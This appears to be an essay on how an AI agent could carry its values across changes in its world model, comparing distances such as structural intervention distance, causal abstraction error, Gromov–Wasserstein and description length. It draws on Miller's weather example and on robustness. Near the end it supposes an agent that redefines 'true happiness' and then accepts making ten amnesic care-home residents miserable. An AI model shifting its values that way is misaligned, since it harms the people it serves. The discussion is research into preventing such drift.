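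The first agent could choose a landmark, such as the Sun, and aim to keep the probe at rest relative to it. If we treat the Sun as moving at constant velocity, this picks out the class of observers at rest relative to the Sun. By the theorem of Lefever and Székely, the agent's theory is then definitionally equivalent to classical kinematics again, even though the Sun has no special role in the laws of motion. Replacing the ether with the Sun may serve the agent well, but conceptual distance does not distinguish this from a return to the ether.

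The direction of the change also matters. An agent that moved from relativity to classical kinematics would keep every concept it had, so all its goals would carry over. Friend and colleagues suggest dropping symmetry for some purposes and counting the steps in each direction separately.

Friend and colleagues chose to count change one relation at a time. Definitionally equivalent theories are at distance zero, so the count does not depend on which terms a theory treats as basic. David Miller had objected that some other ways of comparing theories do depend on this. But the count gives every relation the same weight, whether or not the agent's goal mentions it.

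### Counting causal links

A causal model consists of variables, arrows from each variable to the ones it directly influences, and rules for how each variable gets its value. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. The simplest distance between two models with the same variables is the *structural Hamming distance*, the number of pairs of variables that the two graphs connect differently.

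Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, note that some wrong arrows do much more damage than others. Their distance takes one graph as true and counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the other graph can lead to a wrong conclusion about how intervening on the first variable affects the second. These errors arise because calculating an effect from observations involves correcting for the causes of the first variable, and a wrong graph may list the wrong causes.

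As an example, a greenhouse can be described with three yes/no variables: whether a lamp is on, whether the air is warm, and whether a plant grows. In the heating model, the lamp is on half the time and warms the air. The air is warm with probability 0.8 when the lamp is on and 0.2 when it is off. In the thermostat model, the air is warm half the time and warmth switches on the lamp. The lamp is on with probability 0.8 when the air is warm and 0.2 when it is not. In both models, the plant grows with probability 0.1, plus 0.2 if the lamp is on and a further 0.6 if the air is warm.

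An agent that only watches can't tell the models apart, because every combination of the three variables has the same probability in both. The table shows what happens if the agent intervenes.

| Intervention | Outcome | Heating model | Thermostat model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the lamp | Air is warm | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Turn on the lamp | Plant grows | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Warm the air | Lamp is on | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
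| Warm the air | Plant grows | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Make the plant grow | Lamp is on | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Make the plant grow | Air is warm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The graphs differ in one arrow, so the structural Hamming distance is 1. Four of the six effects differ, so the structural intervention distance is 4. Peters and Bühlmann prove that with p variables, one wrong arrow can make at most 2(p − 1) effects wrong, so 4 is the maximum for one wrong arrow with three variables.

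The structural intervention distance is not symmetric. Suppose a third graph has no arrow between the lamp and warmth. If this graph is true, the heating graph still gets all six effects right, because enough data would show that the lamp and warmth are unrelated despite the extra arrow. If the heating graph is true, the graph without the arrow gets two effects wrong, namely how warming the air affects the lamp and how it affects the plant.

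Because of the asymmetry, every other graph with the same variables is at distance zero from a true graph with no arrows. An agent that started with such a model and measured distances from it this way could translate its values continuously only by giving all these graphs the same values.

Both distances are also whole numbers that ignore how strong the links are. Suppose the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 change to 0.51 and 0.49. The largest gap in the table falls from 0.30 to 0.01, and the largest gap in growth from 0.18 to 0.006, but the two distances are still 1 and 4. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) replaces the count with a real number calculated from data. The calculation uses *kernels*, functions that measure how similar two values of a variable are, and the user has to choose them.

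The structural Hamming distance counts changed arrows, and the structural intervention distance counts wrong effects. Statisticians chose to count all arrows or all effects equally, but the result also depends on which variables the designer chooses. If the designer splits warmth into the warmth of the air and the warmth of the soil, reversing the relation between warmth and the lamp changes two arrows instead of one.

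### Comparing a coarse model with a fine one

Counting arrows works only when the models have the same variables, so it can't compare models with different levels of detail. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) compares a fine causal model with a coarse one. It starts from a map τ that sends each fine state to a coarse state. For example, τ could map the motions of all the molecules in a gas to the gas's temperature.

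Each allowed intervention on the fine model leads to a coarse result in two ways. One can carry out the intervention in the fine model and apply τ to the outcome, or restate the intervention in coarse terms and use the coarse model to predict the outcome. The distance between the two results is averaged over chance events, and the *abstraction error* is the largest such average across all allowed interventions. If the error is zero, the coarse model is an exact abstraction of the fine one.

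When an agent replaces a coarse model with a finer one, τ maps new states to old ones, as de Blanc's state map does, so the agent can use it to transfer the old model's utilities to the new one. If the old utility changes by at most k per unit of distance between coarse states, and the abstraction error is α, then the expected utility of any allowed intervention differs between the two models by at most kα. This amounts to a Lipschitz bound on how much values can change between models that share no variables.

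In the corridor, let τ send the five new cells to old cells 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If the agent starts at the left end, the two results never differ by more than one cell, whatever it does. A utility that rises by one third with each cell therefore differs between them by at most one third at any step. For the original goal, where utility jumps from 0 to 1 at the right end, a one-cell difference can change the utility by 1.

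The error doesn't always stay small when the models change. If a coarse model is an exact abstraction, replacing it with one that is off by α gives an error of at most α. But changing the fine model by α can give an error that is a multiple of α, because Beckers and colleagues define the distances between fine states and between coarse states separately. For example, a 0.01-degree change in a lake's water temperature could change a coarse variable for whether the lake is frozen.

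The unit of change is a unit of distance between coarse states, and the researcher chooses how to measure that distance. Beckers and colleagues call this choice application-dependent, since a researcher who doesn't care about a variable can give it zero weight. The researcher can also decide which interventions count. For example, one could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but heaters don't work that way. Beckers and colleagues therefore define another version of the error that weights each fine intervention by how likely someone is to use it to carry out the coarse one.

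#### Variables that the coarse model leaves out

Suppose an agent's coarse model of the greenhouse contains only the lamp and the plant. It predicts growth with probability 0.78 when the lamp is on and 0.22 when it is off. If the heating model is the fine model and the only allowed intervention is switching the lamp on or off, the error is zero. If someone may also cool the air while the lamp is on, the error rises to 0.48, because the plant grows with probability 0.30 under that intervention and the coarse model still predicts 0.78.

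Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, found that such omissions matter in practice. They took ten simulated systems with generally accepted high-level explanations and altered either the system or the explanation to make the explanation invalid. They tested more than thirty measures to see whether they could tell the valid explanations from the invalid ones. Only measures based on interventions did so reliably, and only if the interventions included variables that the explanation left out. A new measure with this feature, the *Causal Abstraction Error*, passed every test and could converge with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

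These tests are good evidence that matching passive observations is not enough to validate a coarse model. They are less informative about how to find the map, because Méloux and colleagues constructed each map by hand. We can calculate the error even for a very poor map. The definition used in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) allows any map that reaches every coarse state.

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the coarse model from fine measurements, without an expert to propose one. They assume the causal graph behind the measurements is *low-rank*, which roughly means that the influences among many variables pass through a few latent ones. They show that these latent variables form a causal abstraction. An agent with a new, finer model could use such a method to build coarse variables, but it would still have to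 recognise which of them its old goal was about.

### Matching states without a shared vocabulary

Optimal transport can search for a map instead of assuming one. The designer gives each state a weight, and the method looks for the coupling of the two sets of states that has the lowest total cost. But the distance that Calo and colleagues use requires a cost for pairing each state of one model with each state of the other, such as the difference in their rewards. If the two models have no common vocabulary, the designer may not know these costs.

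The *Gromov–Wasserstein distance* needs only distances within each model. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between two old states and d′(y, y′) the distance between two new ones. In its simplest form, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is

min over couplings of Σ |d(x, x′) − d′(y, y′)| · ω(x, y) · ω(x′, y′)

Here ω(x, y) is the weight the coupling gives to the pair x and y, and the sum runs over all pairs of pairs. A coupling scores well if states far apart in one model have partners equally far apart in the other. Anbouhi and colleagues scored their pairings in a similar way, but used the largest mismatch instead of the average.

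Suppose the distance between two cells of a corridor is the number of steps between them, and all the cells of a corridor have equal weight. Each old cell then has weight 1/4 and each new cell 1/5, so if we match the cells in order, each old cell divides its weight between two neighbouring new cells. The average mismatch is half a step, so the distance between the corridors is at most 0.5.

This coupling also provides a state map, which sends the new central cell to old cells 2 and 3 with equal probability, much as de Blanc's map does. But it sends the new fourth cell to the old right end with probability 0.25, so the translated utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0.25 and 1. As with the pairings of Anbouhi and colleagues, the reverse order scores equally well unless the designer also compares sensor readings.

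The Gromov–Wasserstein distance can take any value from zero up, so it need not isolate models. Whether it does can depend on the weights. In the corridors where the agent enters an extra cell with probability p, the distance between two cells can be defined as the length of the shortest possible route. If all cells have equal weight, the extra cell has a fifth of the total weight even at p = 0.0001. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance to the old corridor is then the same for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so it does not shrink as p approaches zero. If each cell's weight is instead the fraction of time that a randomly moving agent spends there, the extra cell's weight and the Gromov–Wasserstein distance both shrink to zero with p.

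Other methods represent each model as a graph of states and actions and look for matching parts. One of them treats two nodes as similar if their neighbours are similar. Visús and colleagues, who survey these methods, warn that structural similarity may not indicate whether what an agent learns in one task will help it in another.

The Gromov–Wasserstein distance is measured in the same units as distances between states inside the models, and the designer chooses those units. In the corridor, the unit is one step. In the sealed room, each model has one state with the air on and one with it off. These states are one step apart in both models, so counting steps again gives a distance of zero between the models. The designer could instead set a living person and a dead one 10 units apart, and the two states of the empty room 1 unit apart. With equal weights, the distance between the models is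 then 4.5, but only because the designer has already decided how much the person's death matters.

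## Testing whether a distance favours one representation

Some distances depend on choices that are harder to spot than the units in the sealed-room example, such as which terms count as basic. To test for this, a designer can redescribe both models in different basic terms, without changing their content, and recompute the distance. If the result changes, the distance is *representation-dependent*.

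If a change of terms alters the distance but not the topology, it affects Lipschitz bounds but not continuity. If the topology changes too, the choice of terms also determines which translations are continuous.

### One error or three

Philosophers of science ran into this problem while trying to explain how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Pavel Tichý proposed counting a theory's errors about basic facts. David Miller objected in 1974 with an example about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) sets out this example in detail.

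The weather is hot, rainy and windy. Three forecasts all predict that it won't be hot. Forecast A is right about the rest, forecast B also gets the rain wrong, and forecast C gets everything wrong. Miller then replaces "rainy" and "windy" with two new words. Weather is *Minnesotan* if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, and *Arizonan* if it is hot if and only if it is windy. For example, hot, rainy weather and cold, dry weather are both Minnesotan.

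| | Hot, rainy, windy? | Errors | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan? | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes, yes, yes | 0 | yes, yes, yes | 0 |
| Forecast A | no, yes, yes | 1 | no, no, no | 3 |
| Forecast B | no, no, yes | 2 | no, yes, no | 2 |
| Forecast C | no, no, no | 3 | no, yes, yes | 1 |

The best forecast in the old words is the worst in the new ones. The new words' more complicated definitions are no reason to prefer the old words, because someone who grew up with the new words would need the same kind of definition for the old ones. For example, they would define weather as rainy if and only if "hot" and "Minnesotan" are both true of it or both false.

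Most redefinitions change the error counts. The eight kinds of weather can be rearranged in 40,320 ways, each corresponding to a choice of three new words. Only 48 of these vocabularies preserve all the counts. They reorder the original words, replace some of them with their opposites, or both. *Defeasible inheritance systems and reactive diagrams* (2008) notes that the count depends on the language even with only two variables.

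Suppose each kind of weather is a world model that an agent might adopt, and the designer lets utilities change by at most 0.3 per error. When an agent moves from the truth to forecast A, a utility may then change by up to 0.3 if the designer counts errors in the old vocabulary, and by up to 0.9 in the new one. Miller's redefinition doesn't affect continuity here, because the counts are whole numbers in either vocabulary, so every model is isolated and every translation is continuous.

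### Reversing numerical accuracy

The same reversal can occur with numerical predictions. *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (Fitelson, 2011) presents an example that Karl Popper constructed with Miller's method. Two theories predict x and y, which could be the velocities of two objects. The new quantities are x′ = y − 2x and y′ = 2y − 3x. The same formulas convert them back to the old ones, x = y′ − 2x′ and y = 2y′ − 3x′.

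| | x | y | x′ | y′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Theory 1 | 0.15 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2 |
| Theory 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Theory 2 is more accurate about both x and y, but Theory 1 is more accurate about both x′ and y′.

Even so, the two descriptions have the same topology. If x and y are each off by at most e, then x′ is off by at most 3e and y′ by at most 5e, and the same limits apply in the other direction. If we measure distance by the largest error, each distance is therefore at most five times the other. A Lipschitz bound still holds when we switch descriptions, with a constant up to five times as large.

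Fitelson extends the reversal to degrees of belief. An agent gives a claim a probability of 1/2 and its negation 1/4, which is inconsistent because the two should add up to 1. James Joyce had proved that for any such agent, some consistent pair of probabilities is more accurate whether or not the claim is true. Here, 5/8 and 3/8 are such a pair. Their inaccuracy, measured by the sum of squared errors, is 0.281 if the claim is true and 0.781 if it is false, compared with 0.313 and 0.813 for the original pair. Fitelson then defines two new quantities in terms of the two probabilities. When we measure errors in these quantities instead, the inconsistent agent is more accurate in both cases, scoring 0.063 against 0.070 if the claim is true and 0.156 against 0.195 if it is false.

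Unlike the linear redescription, this one divides by the difference between the two probabilities, so it gives no result for an agent that assigns 1/2 to each. Two agents with probabilities of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) nearly agree, but they differ by 6.25 in each new quantity. A designer who measured distance this way would let the agent's values jump as its probabilities crossed 1/2.

A redescription can also change the topology of the corridors with an extra cell. Let p* equal p, except that the old corridor (p = 0) has p* = 1 and the five-cell corridor (p = 1) has p* = 0. If distance is the difference in p*, the corridors with p = 0.01, 0.0001 and so on converge to the five-cell corridor instead of the old one. A continuous translation would then have to bring their values close to those for the five-cell corridor, although the agent would almost never enter the fifth cell.

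### What is left if no terms are favoured

If a designer responds by requiring a distance that no redescription can change, hardly any distance qualifies. Suppose d stays the same under every permutation of the models. For any two different models M and N, and any other such pair M′ and N′, some permutation sends M to M′ and N to N′, so d(M, N) = d(M′, N′). All pairs of different models are therefore equally far apart.

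If this common distance is positive, every translation is continuous. If it is zero, only constant translations are.

A few redescriptions are enough to produce this result. If a distance between kinds of weather doesn't depend on the order of the three words, or on whether a word or its opposite is basic, it can depend only on the number of errors. Replacing "rainy" with "Minnesotan" and keeping "windy" turns forecast A's single error into two, and Miller's full vocabulary turns it into three. If these two redefinitions must also leave the distance unchanged, it must be the same for one, two and three errors.

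Counting every possible term, instead of choosing three, doesn't help either. Satosi Watanabe's *ugly duckling theorem* treats any set of things as a property that its members share. Eight kinds of weather form 256 sets. Any two kinds appear together in 64 of these sets and are both absent from another 64, so they differ on the other 128. By the same reasoning, a duckling shares as many properties with a swan as another swan does. *Naturalness and Convex Class Nominalism* attributes a similar conclusion to a 1972 work by Nelson Goodman.

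In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson (2022) calls it absurd that everything should resemble everything else equally, and proposes weighting properties by how natural or important they are. This proposal is hard to use for value translation if "important" means important to the agent's goal. The translation is supposed to determine what matters in the new model, so the distance would be circular, like a bisimulation distance based on rewards.

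A useful distance must therefore stay the same under some redescriptions but not others. Renaming states is an easy case, since de Blanc's first requirement is that names make no difference. Redefining the basic terms is a harder case, and the replies to Miller offer several ways to decide which redefinitions count.

### Are some terms more natural than others?

The most direct reply is that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" describe real divisions in nature, while "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" are artificial. A similar dispute surrounds Goodman's word *grue*. Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before that date. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about unexamined emeralds. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) proves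 a theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

*Not Enough There There* (Titelbaum 2010) proves a result about evidence that closely parallels the permutation proof. It applies to any rule for judging which of two hypotheses some evidence favours. If the evidence and hypotheses have no special logical connections, one can build a language in which swapping some predicates turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence unchanged. A rule that treats all predicates alike must then favour neither hypothesis. To learn anything beyond what the evidence logically implies, an agent must favour some properties before it sees the evidence.

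Titelbaum argues that an agent needs a list of natural properties before it can tell which hypotheses its evidence favours, so it cannot rely on science to discover which properties are natural. Familiarity is not a reliable guide either. When Lavoisier introduced "oxygen", "phlogiston" was the established term, but chemists eventually gave it up. An agent that measured every revision in the terms of its old model would favour its established terms, even those that, like "phlogiston", would later be given up.

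A simple definition is not a reliable guide either. "Bilaterally symmetrical" is a useful property of animals, but defining it in terms of "has a fin on the left" and "has a fin on the ..." requires a complex definition. While Titelbaum was in graduate school, "at home" referred to three different places, but it was still a good predictor of where Titelbaum would be at the end of the day.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a less demanding version of the reply. Evidence such as which properties take part in causal relations might make some vocabularies more probable than others. One could then average the distances computed in each vocabulary, weighted by these probabilities. With equal weights on Miller's two vocabularies, forecasts A, B and C are all 2 errors from the truth. With a weight of 0.9 on the ordinary words, they are 1.2, 2 and 2.8 errors away, which restores the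 original order.

Averaging is riskier when some vocabularies change the topology. Suppose the designer gives p a weight of 0.99 and p* a weight of 0.01. The old corridor and the one with p = 0.0001 barely differ in p, but they differ by 0.9999 in p*, so the average distance between them is about 0.01. Because this distance stays near 0.01 however small p becomes, the old corridor is isolated, and even the jump rule is continuous there. A small weight on one badly chosen term therefore makes the continuity requirement empty at that model, so the designer has to exclude such terms completely.

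### Distances relative to a set of concepts

Tichý replied that the two weather vocabularies are not translations of each other. The truth and forecast A differ in one respect in the ordinary vocabulary, which makes them neighbours, but in three respects in Miller's. If a possibility's identity depends partly on which possibilities are its neighbours, the two vocabularies describe different possibilities, and the distances cannot conflict.

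The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply has a serious drawback. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with either mass and position or mass and momentum as basic, and Tichý's argument would make these different theories. The argument would also be a problem for value translation, because an agent needs to carry its values between models with different basic terms. It could not do this if no description in one model could match a description in the other.

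Raclavský argues in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude* that distance from the truth depends on the system of concepts used, much as the number that expresses a length depends on the unit. On this view, Miller's demand for a distance that stays the same in every vocabulary is unreasonable because nothing could satisfy it. Suitable definitions can make any false theory look as far from the truth as possible.

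A later paper, *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated*, states more formally that the distance depends on the theory, the truth and the conceptual system. Raclavský also accuses Miller of equivocating. If "Minnesotan" is an abbreviation defined by "hot" and "rainy", we should expand it before counting errors, and forecast A has one error in either vocabulary. If "Minnesotan" is instead a basic concept, independent of "rainy", we can no longer use the definitions that made the forecasts equivalent.

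This reply removes the contradiction, but the comparison with units is limited. Switching from metres to yards multiplies all lengths by the same number, so it can't change which of two objects is longer, whereas Miller's redefinition reverses the order of the forecasts. Raclavský acknowledges that the comparison doesn't match Miller's argument in every respect, and intended it only to show that one must state the units.

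Stating the concepts is not enough, because the agent changes its concepts when it changes its model. If its old model uses the ordinary words and its new one uses Miller's, the designer has to choose which to measure the revision in. Using the old words favours the model the agent has just rejected, while using the new ones makes the size of the revision depend on which model the agent adopted. The choice doesn't affect continuity if both sets of concepts give the same topology, as x and y do with x′ and y′. It can still change a Lipschitz bound, so the designer should state the bound together with the concepts used to measure it.

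### Redefinitions that keep the parts of the world separate

The permutation proof allows every rearrangement of the models, but redefining the terms of a richer language may not produce every one. Paris and Vencovska (2017), in *Translation Invariance and Miller's Weather Example*, generalise Miller's argument to languages that describe the properties of objects and the relations between them. They work out exactly which permutations of the basic descriptions a translation can produce.

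Extending the forecasts to seven days shows how such a limit could help. The distance between two forecasts is now the number of days on which they differ. A redefinition of "hot", "rainy" and "windy" that works the same way every day can't change this number, because the forecasts still differ on the same days. The distance is therefore the same in all 40,320 vocabularies, but it still distinguishes forecasts that differ on one day from forecasts that differ on all seven.

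The limit fails if a definition may refer to a particular day, as the definition of "grue" refers to a date. For example, we can define Monday as *rainish* if it rains that day, and any other day as rainish if it rains on both that day and Monday or on neither. A forecast that is wrong only about Monday's rain is then wrong about whether each of the seven days is rainish, while a forecast that is wrong about the rain every day is wrong only about whether Monday is rainish. Counting errors about rainish days instead of rainy days therefore reverses which forecast has fewer errors, as completely as in Miller's example.

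So the designer now has to decide how to divide the world into parts, rather than which properties are natural. This may be an easier choice when the parts are separate places or times. It is much harder when the agent revises its view of what the parts are, for example by replacing atoms with quantum fields in its world model.

### Quantities that every redescription conserves

Another reply is to replace the error count with a quantity that is the same in every vocabulary, such as how much information an agent has. An agent that learns it is rainy rules out four of the eight kinds of weather, which is one bit of information in any vocabulary. But an agent that learns it is windy also gains one bit. If the distance between two models were the difference in their amounts of information, these two agents would have their models at distance zero, and a continuous translation would have to give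 them the same values.

It is better to compare what the agents consider possible, for example by counting the possibilities that only one of two beliefs allows. By this count, "rainy" is 2 away from "rainy or windy", 4 from "windy" and 8 from "not rainy". No permutation of the eight kinds of weather can change these numbers. The permutation proof doesn't apply, because a permutation can't turn a belief that allows four possibilities into one that allows six.

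This distance still can't show which complete descriptions are closer to each other. Any two different ones are 2 apart, since each allows one possibility that the other excludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection to measures based only on a theory's content and whether it is true. The solar system has eight planets, but such a measure would put "ten planets" as far from the truth as "ten billion planets".

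Probabilities allow a finer comparison. If one model gives rain a probability of 0.70 and another gives it 0.71, the total variation between them is 0.01, whatever the designer calls rain. Relabelling the outcomes in the same way for both models never changes total variation, and by Chentsov's theorem the Fisher metric has a similar invariance. A distance between predictions can therefore be unaffected by any relabelling of what the agent observes and still be informative. However, two models that make different predictions with certainty are at the maximum distance, even if one predicts a reading of 20 degrees and the other 21.

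### Applying the test to the candidate distances

Each distance considered so far ignores some differences between models and depends on a choice the designer makes. The table shows the effect of changing that choice.

| Distance | What it ignores | What it holds fixed | Effect of changing what is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted predictive distance | Hidden states and the names of readings | Sensors and actions | Topology |
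| | | Policies compared | Topology |
| | | Discount | Scale, if it stays between 0 and 1 |
| Bisimulation distance with labels | Names of states and duplicate states | Labels and actions | Topology |
| | | Discount | Scale below 1, topology at 1 |
| Bisimulation distance with rewards | Differences that never affect rewards | Rewards | Topology |
| Comparison of natural latents | How each model expresses its latent variables | Split of the observables | Topology |
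| Conceptual distance | Which of several equivalent sets of terms is basic | Cost of adding or removing each concept | Scale, if costs have a positive minimum |
| Structural Hamming distance | Strength of causal links | List of variables | Topology, if dropping a variable makes different graphs coincide |
| Gromov–Wasserstein distance | Names of states | Units of distance inside the models | Scale, if both models change units together |
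| | | Weights of states | Topology |

The predictive distance works well even with grue-like terms. Suppose a designer renames the sensor readings from step 10 onwards, so that "middle" means "right end" and vice versa. If the same renaming applies to both models, every history keeps its probability and no distance changes, provided the designer compares all policies. The distance also rules out p* without appealing to naturalness. Under "always go right", the total variation between two of the corridors is the difference in p, whichever parameter the designer uses to describe them.

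Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of sensors. Adding a sensor that can detect the person in the sealed room separates two models that were at distance zero, which changes the topology. Changing the labels of a bisimulation distance can have the same effect.

Natural latents are vulnerable to a redefinition much like Miller's. Let X₁ and X₂ be two fair bits that agree 99% of the time, and let Y be a third bit that records whether they agree. The pair X₁ and Y contains the same information as the pair X₁ and X₂. But if disagreements occur at random, X₁ and Y are independent, so an agent that splits its observations this way finds nothing for a latent variable to explain. The agent has a concept of a shared bit only if it splits its observations into X₁ and X₂. When the observables are two regions of a gas, their separate locations are a reason to prefer one split. Without such a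 reason, a designer who chose the split would also be choosing the agent's concepts.

Miller's redefinition doesn't change the conceptual distance, because the terms of each weather vocabulary can be defined in the other. Changing how much each concept adds to the distance affects only its scale. But passing the test shows little here, because the distance isolates each theory from every theory not equivalent to it, and so is too crude for continuity to mean anything.

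### Description length

Instead of choosing basic terms, a designer could find the shortest program that converts a complete description of the first model into a complete description of the second, and the shortest program that does the reverse. The distance between the models is the length of the longer program, in bits.

The choice of programming language has a limited effect on this length, because a program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter added at the beginning. If the interpreters between two languages take at most c bits, switching languages changes any distance by at most the constant c. Miller's reversal fits within such a constant, because a short program can define "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan".

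The constant is negligible when models are very far apart. With an interpreter of 1,000 bits, a distance of a million bits changes by at most 0.1%. But continuity concerns models that are close together, where the constant can be larger than the distance. Two models that are 50 bits apart in one language might be 1,050 bits apart in another. If the designer lets utilities change by at most 0.0001 per bit, the limit for this pair is 0.005 in the first language and could be as high as 0.105 in the second.

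Lengths are also whole numbers of bits, so any two models are either at distance zero or at least one bit apart. This makes every translation between models that the distance separates continuous. Dividing by the length of the models doesn't solve this, because only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so each model has only finitely many close neighbours.

Description length can also be a poor measure of how much a change affects predictions or values. Changing p from 0 to a tiny number with 20 random digits takes about 66 bits, even if the number is so small that the agent will almost certainly never notice the extra cell. In a suitable language, a single bit can record whether the sealed room contains a person. A limit on the change in values per bit would let the agent revise its values far more in response to the 20 digits than in response to the person.

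## How much continuity to require

After choosing the distances, a designer has to decide whether to require continuity and how strictly. The main argument for requiring it is that agents estimate their models from limited and noisy data.

### Values that depend on noise

Suppose an agent is in the four-cell corridor and checks for an extra cell before the right end. It walks right from the left end 100 times and estimates p, the probability of landing in the extra cell, as the fraction of walks in which its sensor reads "middle" at step 3. The true p is zero, but the sensor misreads the right end as "middle" with probability 0.005. The chance of at least one such error in 100 walks is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%.

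A single error raises the estimate of p to 0.01. The linear rule then lowers the utility of the right end from 1 to 0.995, while the jump rule lowers it to 0.5. With 10,000 walks, at least one error is practically certain, so collecting more data makes the jump rule worse. An agent that knows the error rate can subtract it, but the estimate will often still be slightly above zero.

The jump rule lacks *qualitative robustness*, a property that the statistician Frank Hampel defined in 1971. According to *A Composite Divergence Approach to Robust Multivariate Estimation* (2026), an estimator has this property if a small change in the distribution that generates the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates, for all large enough samples. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) describes it as essentially the continuity of the function that turns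 distributions into estimates.

Lauwers gives a similar reason for continuity in social choice, which is that errors in reporting or observing people's preferences should not unduly affect a collective decision. This reason does not apply when preferences are easy to tell apart, as when people rank a few candidates. For value translation, this suggests that continuity matters more for quantities the agent can only estimate, like p, than for those it can determine exactly, like the number of cells.

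De Blanc argues for continuity on the grounds that two models of the same reality should resemble each other. This argument is most convincing for situations that both models describe well. Classical and quantum physics nearly agree about the temperature of a room, so an agent that switches between them should value a room at 20 degrees about as much as before. We have less reason to expect a resemblance where the old model predicts badly.

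Stuart Armstrong studies how to extend an AI system's concepts to new situations. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says people's preferences about diamonds were clear in the situations where they first collected them. If those preferences did not suddenly flip there, he sees no reason for an extension of them to flip later.

A continuous translation can't remove jumps that arise earlier, when the agent infers its model from data. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) show in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* how two analysts with nearly identical assumptions can reach very different conclusions. Both estimate the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 from a single observed value of 0.5. Their models differ only in a narrow gap around 0.5, where the second model makes observations a billion times less likely unless the average is close to 1. The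 first analyst's estimate is 0.5, and the second's is close to 1. With precise enough measurements, this can happen however narrow the gap is, so the models can be arbitrarily close in total variation.

The second model looks contrived because its gap is exactly where the observation fell. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst case in this kind of analysis always depends on the data. They also note that Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. The corridor's three sensor readings are an example, but very finely divided measurements can behave like continuous ones.

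### When a sharp change is right

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that a 50-bit update can entirely replace an agent's concepts. Some commenters on the paper doubt that this is a fault. One of them gives the example of two rival theories of how to predict brain activity. A short paper reports an experiment that decides between them, and researchers who read it rightly reorganise their concepts. They could learn the same thing by skimming the abstract or by studying the raw data and repeating the experiment, so the length of the message is a poor guide to how much they should change their minds.

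This is a good argument against limiting the change in values per bit of evidence. But continuity depends on the distance between the models, not on the length of the message. Suppose a reader gives the second theory a probability of 0.001, and the experiment's result is a million times as likely under that theory. The reader's probability for it then rises to 0.999. Wherever the theories disagree, the reader's predictions change almost completely, so the old and new models are far apart and continuity allows a large change in values.

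Another commenter expects *phase changes*, where a small revision reorganises an agent's concepts, but would prefer them to be rare. Continuity rules out phase changes in values altogether. That requirement may be too strong, since the two-room example showed that a translation that ignores names must either jump somewhere or leave the agent indifferent somewhere.

Owhadi and colleagues also argue that robustness conflicts with learning. In one example, an analyst estimates how often a quantity between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.75, assuming only that its expected average is 0.375. Before the analyst sees any data, the estimate can be as high as 0.5, depending on the prior. If every candidate distribution gives the data the same probability, this maximum stays at 0.5, but the analyst learns nothing from the data. If the candidates' probabilities for the data can differ from a reference value by a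 factor of 2 in either direction, the maximum rises to 0.8 for very precise data. With a factor of 10, it rises to 0.99. An agent whose values hardly responded to evidence would be robust in the same unhelpful way.

### Changes in values and changes in plans

An agent's rating of an action depends on the probability and utility of each outcome. A sudden change in the rating can come from either.

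Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to a patient's recovery. It believes the patient will recover with probability 0.9 if given an antibiotic and 0.4 otherwise. It then learns that the patient is allergic to the antibiotic and lowers its 0.9 estimate to 0.1. The agent should abruptly stop recommending the drug, although it values recovery exactly as before.

*Reward splintering for AI design* describes an abrupt change in what an agent values for its own sake. The agent aims to make people happy, and it comes to distinguish happiness from "true happiness". If it decides that people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, do not have true happiness, it becomes free to sacrifice their happiness to other goals. For example, a plan might make ten care-home residents with amnesia miserable and one other resident happy. If the agent counts each resident's change in happiness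 as one point, the plan scores −9 before the redefinition and +1 afterwards, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the plan's effects.

The case for requiring continuity is much stronger when the utility of an outcome jumps, as in the care home example, than when a plan's rating changes because the agent has learned a fact. A designer who compares the values of policies across two models will count both kinds of change. One way to separate them is to describe the same outcome in both models and check whether its utility has changed. This works only if the agent can recognise the outcome in both models, which already requires part of the translation between them.

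### What should a diamond maker do with carbon-13?

Armstrong argues that an agent's old goal may not determine what it should value in a new model. Suppose an agent has learned to make diamonds from examples in which all the carbon is carbon-12, the most common form. The examples label carbon-12 diamonds as good. They label all other elements, and carbon-12 in any other arrangement, as bad. The agent then discovers carbon-13, whose atoms have one more neutron but form the same chemical bonds.

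The agent could treat carbon-13 like carbon-12 and value it in the form of diamond, or treat it like the other elements and never value it. Both choices fit all the examples. Armstrong concludes that the question has no answer as posed, and that any formula that produces one depends on an added assumption.

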